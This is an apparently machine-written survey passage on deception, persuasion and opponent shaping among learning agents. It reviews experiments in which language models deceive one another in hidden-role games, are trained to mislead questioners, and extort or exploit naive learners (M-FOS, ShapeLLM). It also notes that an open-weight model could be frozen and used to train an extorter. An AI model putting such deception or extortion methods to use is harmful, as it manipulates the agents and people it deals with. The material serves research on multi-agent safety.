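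When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. If a message contained useful information, the receiver would gain by using it and the sender would lose, so the sender would stop sending the message.

### Choosing what the other side can find out

A sender can do better than babbling if it can make a commitment, meaning a binding restriction on its own future actions that others can verify. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this case in 2011 and called it Bayesian persuasion. The sender commits to a test before knowing the result, and the receiver knows how the test works and sees the result.

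Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3, and a buyer will buy only if it thinks the probability is at least 0.5. With no test, the seller never makes a sale. With a perfect test, it sells whenever the product is good, which is 30% of the time. But the seller can do better with a test that passes every good product and also 3/7 of the bad ones:

- Probability of a pass: 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6
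- Probability that a product is good if it passes: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The buyer is now only just willing to buy whenever the product passes, so the seller makes a sale 60% of the time. No other test can produce more sales, because the buyer's belief must average 0.3 over all possible results and so can't reach 0.5 more than 60% of the time.

This test is worthless to the buyer. If a good product is worth 1 more than its price and a bad one 1 less, the buyer gains 1 in 30% of cases and loses 1 in another 30%, which averages zero, while a perfect test would earn it 0.3 on average. The seller still hasn't lied, and the buyer's belief is accurate, since exactly half of the products that pass are good.

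The seller can persuade the buyer with a test only if it commits to the test before seeing the product. If it could secretly change the test afterwards, it would pass every product, and the buyer would ignore the result, which would then be cheap talk. A buyer's agent that receives a favourable result should therefore check who chose the test and whether they could have changed it after seeing the product.

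### How deception survives

In both theories, the receiver has a correct model of how the sender behaves, so it can be wrong in a particular case but not on average. Of all the products it considers 50% likely to be good, half are good. Averaged over all the results the sender might produce, the receiver's belief equals its initial belief. In the test above, this average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The sender can choose how to spread the receiver's belief around that average, but can't raise the average.

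Yet people fall for cheap talk, even from their enemies. In one of Crawford's examples, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary in 1944 to suggest that they would invade France at Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. According to equilibrium theory, the Germans should have ignored the fake army. A true message can deceive too. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lies in ambush beside a road and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road, and walks into the ambush.

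Crawford says that equilibrium theory doesn't explain systematic deception of this kind. Equilibrium assumes that the players have predicted each other correctly, which they may be unable to do in a first encounter. In his 2003 model, some players follow fixed rules, such as always believing a message or always inverting it, while others reason strategically and know that the first group exists. A strategic sender that can't tell which kind of receiver it faces can gain by lying if believers are common enough.

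Ettinger and Jehiel (2004), in *Towards a theory of deception*, explain it differently. In their model, receivers know how each type of sender behaves on average, but wrongly assume that this behaviour doesn't vary with the situation.

Suppose half of all suppliers are honest and half are opportunists. Each supplier handles three small orders and then a large one. Honest suppliers always tell the truth about quality. Opportunists tell the truth about the small orders and lie about the large one, so 75% of their statements are true. A buyer's agent knows that figure but doesn't know that the lie always comes on the large order. After three true statements, it makes the following calculation.

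1. An honest supplier would make three true statements with probability 1. The agent thinks an opportunist would do so with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42.
2. The probability that the supplier is honest therefore rises from 50% to 1/1.42, or about 70%.
3. The probability that the next statement is true is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.75, or about 93%.

Three true statements about small orders don't help the agent tell which kind of supplier it is dealing with, because both kinds make them. The supplier's claim about the large order has only a 50% chance of being true. More data of the same kind would only confirm the 75% figure. The agent would have to record small and large orders separately to protect itself.

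The receiver in the ultimatum game makes a related mistake. If the three types on its list were the only ones, and equally common, it would correctly judge 98% of the senders that opened with the high offer. In both cases, the deceiver succeeds by behaving in a way that the target's model does not include.

### Whether language models can change other models' beliefs

The agents in these models calculate exactly what their targets will conclude, but language models are not guaranteed to do so. Researchers often have language models play games with hidden roles to test whether they can deceive each other. In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who have to complete tasks around a map, and a minority are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. The players periodically stop to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication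 in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the game as a test because its rules give crewmates a reason to cooperate and impostors a reason to deceive.

In Among Us, an impostor can win without deceiving anyone, for instance by hiding until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis, therefore measures beliefs directly. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, uses a text version of the game with five to seven players, one or two of them impostors. At each meeting, every living agent reports how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor, before anyone speaks and again after three rounds of discussion. An impostor's score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it. If their suspicion rises from 40% to 50%, the score is −0.10.

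Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models. In 1,920 of the games, all the players were copies of one model. Every model's average score in those games was negative, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167, which means that impostors were, on average, more suspected after a meeting than before it. Impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, and their chances also depended on how many players were on each side. Crewmates won 92% to 94% of games with one impostor, but only 46% of games with four crewmates and two impostors.

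In the remaining 6,798 games, one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors. A model's win rate as an impostor correlated only weakly with how much it lowered suspicion (0.22) and more closely with a measure that combined kills and survival (0.47). Its win rate as a crewmate correlated strongly with how well it identified impostors (0.81). Larger open-weight models detected impostors better than smaller ones but weren't better at deceiving.

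These results probably understate what the models can do. When a player's claim contradicted the game's records, the program added a "lie detected" label to the listeners' prompts, which is help that listeners outside the game rarely get. The score also has no baseline. Crewmates who share what they have seen will often become more suspicious of the real impostor whatever it says, so an impostor that halved this increase would still get a negative score.

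The benchmark helped the impostors by giving them an alibi and three lies to choose from, and by rejecting statements in which they incriminated themselves. With the rejection check on, the share of impostors' statements that contained a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the models invent their own lies.

Existing tests of this kind also cover talk more than action. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that they can't test for non-verbal deception, and moves the game into the 3D world of Minecraft, where the agents see images and move around.

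Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, tested deception in private conversation. One model, the defender, knows a secret, such as an employee's division, department and team. Another model, the attacker, tries to extract it. The defender succeeds only if the attacker ends the conversation satisfied, with a false answer and no new true information. In about two thirds of the scenarios, the attacker already knows part of the answer and can use it to catch a lie. The defender isn't told what the attacker knows.

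The researchers wrote 300 scenarios, trained defenders on 225, and tested them on the other 75, with two conversations per scenario. The table shows the results against the standard attacker.

| Defender | Fooled an attacker that knew part of the answer | Fooled the attacker, all scenarios | Correctly estimated what the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 4% | 37% | not measured |
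| Qwen3-14B, told to model the attacker's beliefs and mislead | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, same instructions | 27% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same instructions | 34% | 58% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool | 34% | 47% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to estimate what the attacker knows | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for both | 42% | 51% | 59% |

The sixth row is the most informative because Xiao and colleagues rewarded that defender only for working out what the attacker already knew, and its success at fooling well-informed attackers tripled. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that modelling a target's beliefs helps an agent to manipulate them. The skill may be fairly simple, though. Trained defenders asked more diagnostic questions and had longer conversations, so they may have improved mainly by finding out more before they lied.

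The trained 14-billion-parameter model beats the much larger commercial ones when the attacker knows part of the answer, which is the case in about 50 test scenarios, but Gemini 3 Pro did best across all scenarios. Training for both goals was also not always best. When the attacker bluffed about what it knew, the defender trained only to fool the attacker succeeded in 46% of the harder scenarios, while the one trained for both goals succeeded in 34% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 21%.

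All the attackers were versions of one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their prompts set a trust score that started at 5, listed what should raise or lower it, and required them to quit when it reached zero. An attacker without such a script might be easier or harder to fool. The experiment measured the attackers' beliefs by asking for them, but the work on stated beliefs found that a model's answer doesn't always match the belief it acts on.

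Impostors in Mirakhor's games usually raised suspicion, while defenders in Xiao and colleagues' conversations often deceived their attackers. One likely reason is that the crewmates had other sources of information and the attackers had almost none. The defenders also succeeded much less often when the attacker knew even part of the answer in advance. An agent that suspects deception can therefore test for it by asking questions whose answers it already knows, without revealing that it knows them.

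### Detecting deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues propose a defence called ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), which relies on a shallow agent's ability to notice behaviour that fits none of its hypotheses. In the ultimatum game, it gives the receiver two tests to run on each type of sender on its list.

In the first test, the receiver checks whether the offers resemble what that type would send. It simulates many sequences of offers from the type and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real sequence fails if it compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones. For example, a long run of 0.1 offers from a supposedly random sender would fail because it would shrink too much.

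The second test compares what the receiver has earned with what it should have earned. A random sender's 12 offers add up to 6 on average, and the total falls outside the range from 4 to 8 only about 6% of the time. A receiver that has accepted every offer and collected only 2 has good reason to think the sender isn't random, even if it doesn't know what the sender is doing.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. Once no types are left, it concludes that it faces a sender outside its model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This is the same permanent punishment used in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it lowers the receiver's payoff as well as the sender's. The threat deters a sender of depth 1 because that sender can simulate the receiver and see that it would carry out the threat.

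The sender in these simulations knew exactly how the tests worked. It still imitated a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Unless the tests were lenient, the sender with a threshold of 0.5 usually found that deception no longer raised its earnings and stopped making offers the receiver would take.

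A defence can narrow the gap between sender and receiver and still leave the receiver worse off. Against deceptive senders, the receiver earned between almost nothing and almost 0.5 per round, depending on how strict the tests were. In some settings it earned less than half of what it earned with no defence, because the game ended early and both sides lost.

The defence works more cleanly in the game with two payoff tables. When the deceptive row player meets a column player that reasons more deeply and sees through its bluff, the column player's choices fail a simpler version of the first test. The row player then switches to the row with the best worst-case result, which under table 1 is the top row, the honest choice. The column player's best response is the column with a payoff of 0, so neither player exploits the other.

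The main drawback of strict tests is that they also flag senders that really are random, so the receiver refuses offers it should have accepted. Punishing a random sender doesn't help, because it doesn't respond to refusals. One setting illustrated in the paper accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender would fall outside that range more than half the time in each round, and a single failure is permanent. A partner that is more generous than expected can even trigger the second test.

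Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found none that was best against every sender. An agent would have to choose its settings without knowing how many of its partners are honest. Honest partners can also look suspicious, for example because of a slip or a wrong assumption in the agent's own model. The researchers suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that an agent with weak evidence could respond more mildly than by ending all cooperation.

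## How an agent steers what another agent learns

The receivers and attackers described so far changed their beliefs during a game but kept the same rules for acting on them. A learning agent also changes those rules, called its policy, so another agent can steer what it learns. This is called opponent shaping. The easiest target is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

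### Why two naive learners end in mutual defection

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates half the time, whatever happened before, and earns 2.25 per round on average. A calculates that it would earn 2.40 if it cooperated only 40% of the time and B didn't change, so it makes the change. B does the same calculation and makes the same change, so each now earns 2.04. Both keep reasoning this way and cooperate less and less, until they always defect and earn 1.

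A would learn to cooperate if B played tit-for-tat. But B has little reason to start, because reciprocating benefits B mainly after A has learned that cooperation is rewarded, and B assumes that A will never learn anything.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with agents that each learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which is enough to express tit-for-tat. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player −3. These payoffs can be read as years in prison. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

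### Anticipating the other agent's next update

Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, a learning rule in which an agent accounts for how its policy will affect the other agent's next update.

Let x be the numbers that define A's policy and y the numbers that define B's. Let V_A(x, y) and V_B(x, y) be the total payoffs that A and B can expect from those policies. If A is a naive learner, it takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest while y stays the same:

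change in x = α × ∂V_A/∂x

Here ∂V_A/∂x, the gradient, is the rate at which A's payoff rises as x increases, and α sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that B is about to take a naive step of its own:

Δy = β × ∂V_B/∂y

It then tries to maximise its payoff after that step, V_A(x, y + Δy). For a small step, this is approximately

V_A(x, y) + Δy × ∂V_A/∂y

The size and direction of Δy depend on x, because A's policy affects which changes would benefit B. Differentiating with respect to x therefore gives an extra term:

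change in x = α × [∂V_A/∂x + β × ∂V_A/∂y × ∂²V_B/∂x∂y]

The first term in the brackets is the naive learner's gradient. The second multiplies how much A gains when B's policy changes by how much a change in A's policy alters B's next learning step. If B's policy doesn't matter to A, or A can't affect what B learns, the second term is zero and A learns naively.

For example, suppose B cooperates in half the rounds at random, and A copies B's previous move half the time and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the naive gradient for how often A copies B is −0.75, because copying B more often means cooperating more often, and this gradient treats B's behavior as fixed. But copying B more often also increases how much B gains by cooperating. Both factors in the second term equal 3, so if β is 0.1, the term is 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9. The total is +0.15, so a LOLA agent copies B more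 often, while a naive learner would copy B less often.

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the score for full cooperation, and played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of runs. When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. The naive learner still did better than it would have done against another naive learner.

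### What LOLA has to assume

A LOLA agent needs to know B's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens when it has to estimate the policy from B's behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's policies took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the policies did so about 60% of the time.

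The assumption about the learning rule causes a different problem. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape the other agent without having to adapt to its shaping. The effect can be severe in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA agents go straight to teach the other driver to swerve. This works against naive learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

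Later researchers tried to fix the rule. Foerster and colleagues had left out the part of the derivative that covers how A's policy changes the value to A of B's next step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) finds that restoring it is key to making the method stable. According to *LOQA* (2024), *COLA* drops the assumption that the other agent is naive. A LOLA agent also looks only one update ahead, so it can't plan to lose for a while to teach the other agent something useful.

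### Learning to steer by trial and error

Lu and colleagues avoided these assumptions with a method called M-FOS. Their agent, the shaper, learns how to influence a learner by practising on it over repeated sessions.

1. The shaper meets an opponent with a new, random policy.
2. The two play an episode, meaning a complete repeated game.
3. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule, which the shaper doesn't need to know.
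4. The shaper chooses its policy for the next episode.
5. After 100 opponent updates, the shaper adjusts its way of choosing policies to raise its total reward over the whole session.

Because the reward covers the whole session, the shaper can learn to give up some reward early for a larger gain later. The table shows average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

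| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner gains from meeting a LOLA agent but is worse off against M-FOS than it would be under permanent mutual defection. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates reliably, then alternates between outright defection and a policy that still gives the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner changes its policy only a little after each episode, so it is always responding to what M-FOS did earlier. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses this result as a case study of how one AI system can attack another.

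The main results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Lu and colleagues trained the shaper in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was an evolutionary search that keeps the best of many random variations. Reinforcement learning produced the reported result against the naive learner, but it only drew against LOLA, at −1.03 to −1.02, and only the evolutionary search learned to exploit LOLA.

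M-FOS also needs training conditions that a real agent may not have. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper could read the opponent's current policy directly, though not its learning rule. In the Coin Game it saw only past play, and it still scored 44 points to the naive learner's −25. In both games it practised on many fresh opponents. An agent that meets a rival once, and has no copy or simulation of it, can't learn to shape it in this way.

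### Extortion

When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that found the best reply before every episode, the shaper could no longer exploit slow learning. It still averaged a score of −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, by adopting a strategy close to one William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

Press and Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force the two players' average payoffs to keep to a fixed linear relation, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortion strategy uses this power to take most of the gain from cooperation. With an extortion factor of 3, for instance, the relation is

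(extorter's payoff − 1) = 3 × (victim's payoff − 1)

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. Whenever the victim's average payoff goes up by 1, the extorter's goes up by 3. One strategy that enforces this has the following probabilities.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
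| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter switches to defecting with probability 2/13 after a round in which it cooperated, and switches back with probability 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run, the two switches happen equally often, so the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average.

- The extorter's average payoff is 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73.
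- The victim's average payoff is 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 0 = 1.91.

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter gains 2.73 over the mutual defection payoff of 1, and the victim gains 0.91. If the victim cooperates at random in half the rounds, it averages 1.52 and the extorter 2.56. If it never cooperates, both end up with 1. The victim does best by cooperating fully, even though the extorter gains three times as much. A naive learner that adjusts its policy to earn more will therefore move towards full cooperation.

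Extortion also works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which people played against computers that used either an extortion strategy or a generous one. The extortion strategy earned more when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

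A victim can resist if it realises that the extorter might change. Always defecting lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73, so an extorter that is also learning has the stronger reason to back down. *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies of this general kind, which can lead to fairness and cooperation. Such resistance is a threat that works only if the extorter expects the victim to keep it up. A naive learner can't make this threat, because it always moves towards whatever gives it a higher payoff against the extorter's current strategy.

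### Steering a language model during training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied model-free shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In each round, each player received a description of the game and wrote a single token, such as "C" or "D", as its move.

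The researchers trained both players with reinforcement learning. The naive player saw only the latest moves and updated its parameters after each episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome over five episodes and updated only after all five. It could therefore learn how its play in one episode affected the naive player's behaviour in the next.

The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone gets 4 instead of 5. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If one hunts a hare and the other hunts a stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

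| Game | Two naive players | Shaper | Naive player facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected in nearly every round while the naive player kept cooperating. This left the naive player worse off than extortion would have, even though it could have earned at least 1 by defecting. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the naive player cooperating, and then cut it further. The naive player probably kept cooperating because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defection, and so rarely finds out that defection earns more.

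The stag hunt had the opposite result because the shaper itself did better when both players hunted stags. Two naive players settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, but the shaper led a naive player to hunt stags instead. In another test, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the other player's payoffs alone. The naive player then earned 2.86, close to the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. So whether shaping helps or harms the other agent depends on the payoffs the shaper is trained to maximize.

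Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive players a count of past outcomes within the episode, and both players still ended up defecting. The shaper's advantage seems to come from observing the other player across several updates and training on the combined reward.

The scores come from pairs that had trained together, so they don't show that a shaper could exploit a model it hadn't trained with. Garcia Segura and colleagues did vary the opponent's initial tendency to cooperate, but they trained a new shaper for each opponent. They also used only one small model, and the players couldn't talk. They leave open whether negotiation or statements of intent would make shaping easier or harder.

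### From mutual extortion to cooperation

The targets discussed so far all learned by changing their parameters, but a language model can also adapt through in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, and what happens when two agents that learn this way interact.

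Their agents were small neural networks that read the history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and chose the next move. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other got −1. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

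Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation one step at a time.

1. **Varied partners produce adaptation.** They trained an agent against the simple opponents only. No single policy does well against all of them, so the agent learned to work out from the first moves how its opponent behaved and to switch to the best reply within the same game.
2. **Adaptation makes extortion possible.** They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate on unequal terms.
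3. **Mutual extortion turns into cooperation.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and each adapted. They became more cooperative within a game, and further training reinforced the change.

The third step is surprising, because two players who stuck to the extortion strategy described earlier would both end up with the payoff for mutual defection. A's gain over that payoff can't be three times B's while B's is three times A's unless both gains are zero. The agents escape this outcome only because they keep adapting. An agent that is being extorted earns more by cooperating more, so as each agent adapts to the other's extortion, it gives up some of its own.

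The mixed training includes both kinds of opponent throughout. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues observed agents trying to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperating more as it went on. When an opponent turned out to be a simple one that didn't reciprocate, the agents mostly defected.

Weis and colleagues also removed one part of the training at a time. In the first ablation, they took away the simple opponents, so the agents no longer had to adapt to strangers. In the second, they kept the simple opponents but told each agent at the start what it was facing, either by revealing a simple opponent's probabilities or by marking the opponent as another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection. An agent told that it faces another learner doesn't have to infer anything from the opponent's moves, so it doesn't adapt in a way the other learner can exploit. The pair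 then behaves like two naive learners.

### What this route to cooperation depends on

Cooperation requires each agent to be open to extortion by the other. If only one is, the process stops at the second step, and one agent keeps most of the gain. Weis and colleagues build on an earlier account by Meulemans and colleagues, in which cooperation also requires a mixed population. Agents learn to extort from partners that give in, and then learn to cooperate from partners that extort them back. The M-FOS agents that cooperated with each other were trained in a similar way. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

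The result also depends on how the agents are trained. Weis and colleagues used one method in which the network learns to predict the whole course of a game and chooses moves by simulating the next 15 rounds, and another in which it learns directly from rewards. Both led to cooperation in the mixed training. But when two extorters trained by the second method met in the third step, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers prove that the first method has stable points under certain assumptions, but they don't prove that those points are cooperative.

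The length of the game may also matter. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so by backward induction, players who can count the rounds should defect in all of them. Weis and colleagues say that networks this small play 100 rounds as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might notice the end and exploit it.

### Whether the results apply to deployed models

Weis and colleagues expect the same process to work for large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied data. That is plausible, but their experiment involved only small networks playing one game with two moves. Language models may not adapt to their opponents as those agents did, and Teo's Qwen models did not. If a model doesn't adapt, an opponent can't use adaptation to extort it or to draw it into cooperation.

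Deployed agents may also know more about each other than the agents in the experiment did. If an agent announces which company or model it represents, its counterpart is much like the agents in the second ablation, where knowing the opponent's identity led to defection. The comparison isn't exact, because a name reveals less about an agent's behaviour than a list of its probabilities does.

An agent can shape another model's parameters only if that model learns from its interactions. Foerster and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars whose manufacturer regularly retrains them on data from the whole fleet. If a developer retrains a model only a few times a year, the shaping agent has very few updates to learn from, and its conversations might be a tiny part of the training data. In-context learning is easier to influence because the model can adapt with every message, but the effect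 normally disappears when the conversation ends.

One-sided extortion requires less than mutual extortion because only one agent has to be trained against the other. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep its parameters fixed, and train another agent against it for as many games as their compute allows, as Weis and colleagues did in their second step. If the model adapts in context, the trained agent might learn to exploit every deployed copy of it. Mutual extortion, the third step, would also require the model's developer to train it against such extorters.

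## How agents that predict each other reach agreements that last

Mutual extortion can lead two learning agents to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why they would keep cooperating once they stop learning. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner is about to cooperate can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and no court will make it pay compensation. It will keep to the agreement only if it expects to lose more than this gain of 2 by breaking it.

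### The threat of future punishment

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection deters A if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. To find this threshold for other payoffs, divide what A gains by defecting once by the difference between the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection:

(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At that threshold, A expects just one more round on average. A larger payoff for defecting alone raises the threshold. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, at which A would expect three more rounds on average. Economists call this a condition on patience, because δ can also measure how much an agent values the next round's payoff compared with this round's.

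The folk theorem extends this result to other games and agreements. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. The theorem states that if some pattern of moves gives every player an average payoff above its minimax payoff, and the players are patient enough, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces the same average payoffs.

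In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can guarantee that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so do many lopsided agreements. For example, if B always cooperates and A defects in every fourth round, A averages 3.5 and B averages 2.25. If any breach leads to permanent defection, B does best to keep to this agreement when δ is at least about 0.71. The theorem doesn't predict which agreement the agents will reach or how they will divide the gains. It also applies when an agreement harms outsiders, so the same threat can keep a cartel's prices high.

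The threat of permanent punishment can fail to deter defection when agents predict each other well. After a defection, both would earn more by forgiving it and starting again than by punishing each other forever. If A expects B to forgive, the threat doesn't deter A. B therefore has to convince A that it would carry out a punishment that hurts them both.

### Reputation when the end is known

If both agents know that the game will last ten rounds, backward induction rules out cooperation even in the first. In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about the other player's type can restore cooperation.

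Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that its partner will cooperate until betrayed, and that otherwise the partner will defect in every round. A compares two plans for the ten rounds.

| A's plan | Total if the partner cooperates until betrayed | Total if the partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round, but stop if betrayed | 32 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

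The first plan gains 18 against a cooperative partner and loses 1 against a defector. If q is the probability that the partner is cooperative, the plan is better when 18q > 1 − q, which means q must be above 1/19, or about 5%. For N rounds, the gain is 2(N − 1) and the threshold is 1/(2N − 1), so with 100 rounds a probability of about 0.5% is enough.

This calculation assumes that a selfish partner defects from the start. But a selfish partner that can predict A's plan would do better to imitate the cooperative type and defect later. Kreps and colleagues studied a game in which both players reason about this and one of them might be committed to tit-for-tat. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the initial probability of that commitment but not on the length of the game. Even a tiny probability can therefore support cooperation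 through most of a very long game.

Cooperation between selfish players also tends to break down before the last round, because each wants to defect just before the other does. Near the end, a selfish player may choose randomly between cooperating and defecting. Each time the player cooperates, the other then becomes more confident that the player is committed to cooperating, and so has a reason to continue.

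A selfish partner that cooperates to protect its reputation is manipulating A's beliefs, but A can gain from this. If the two cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the last two, each earns 26 instead of the 10 they would get by always defecting. A may know that selfish partners imitate committed ones and still do better by cooperating when it is unsure which kind it faces.

### Useful false beliefs

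Players in the reputation model hold accurate beliefs about how often each type occurs, but in some evolutionary models, mistaken beliefs can spread because they help the agents that hold them.

In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at each step. The player who ends the game gets the larger share of the pot, for example four fifths. If one player passes and the other then stops, the player who passed gets one fifth of the doubled pot, which is half of what stopping would have given them. By backward induction, the first player should therefore stop at once and take 0.4, leaving 0.1. If the game reaches its sixth step, the pot is 16, and even the smaller share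 is 3.2.

Some simulated players used level-k reasoning with occasional errors. Some of these erred in either direction, but optimists tended to err towards stopping later and pessimists towards stopping earlier. Other players didn't reason about their partner, or always stopped at the first opportunity. More players copied the strategies that earned more.

With the error rate fitted to one set of human experiments, optimists with a single level of reasoning took over the population once earnings influenced imitation strongly enough. With a lower error rate, fitted to another set of experiments, optimists made up more than 60% of the population, and two levels of reasoning became the most common depth. Stopping immediately never took over. It won under strong selection in an earlier model by Rand and Nowak, but that model had no reasoning errors.

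Optimists do well in the centipede game because the pot doubles whenever someone passes, and Saponara and colleagues found that in longer games optimists succeeded over a wider range of error rates. Too many errors made any reasoning a disadvantage. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) reports a similar effect in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. When players' perception of either the cost of contributing or its benefit could evolve, but not both, they became more optimistic than the facts justified, and cooperated and earned more.

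A different false belief could support cooperation in a game played only once. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, analyses players who believe that others will correctly predict whatever they decide. Such a player expects the other to match its choice, so it compares a payoff of 1 for mutual defection with 3 for mutual cooperation, and cooperates. Fourny observes that people who think others can predict them are less likely to betray others, whether or not they are right. But if only one player holds the belief, the other can defect and earn 5. Two computer programs can avoid this risk if each can read the other.

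### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's code as input and then chooses a move. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though researchers had proposed similar games as early as the 1980s.

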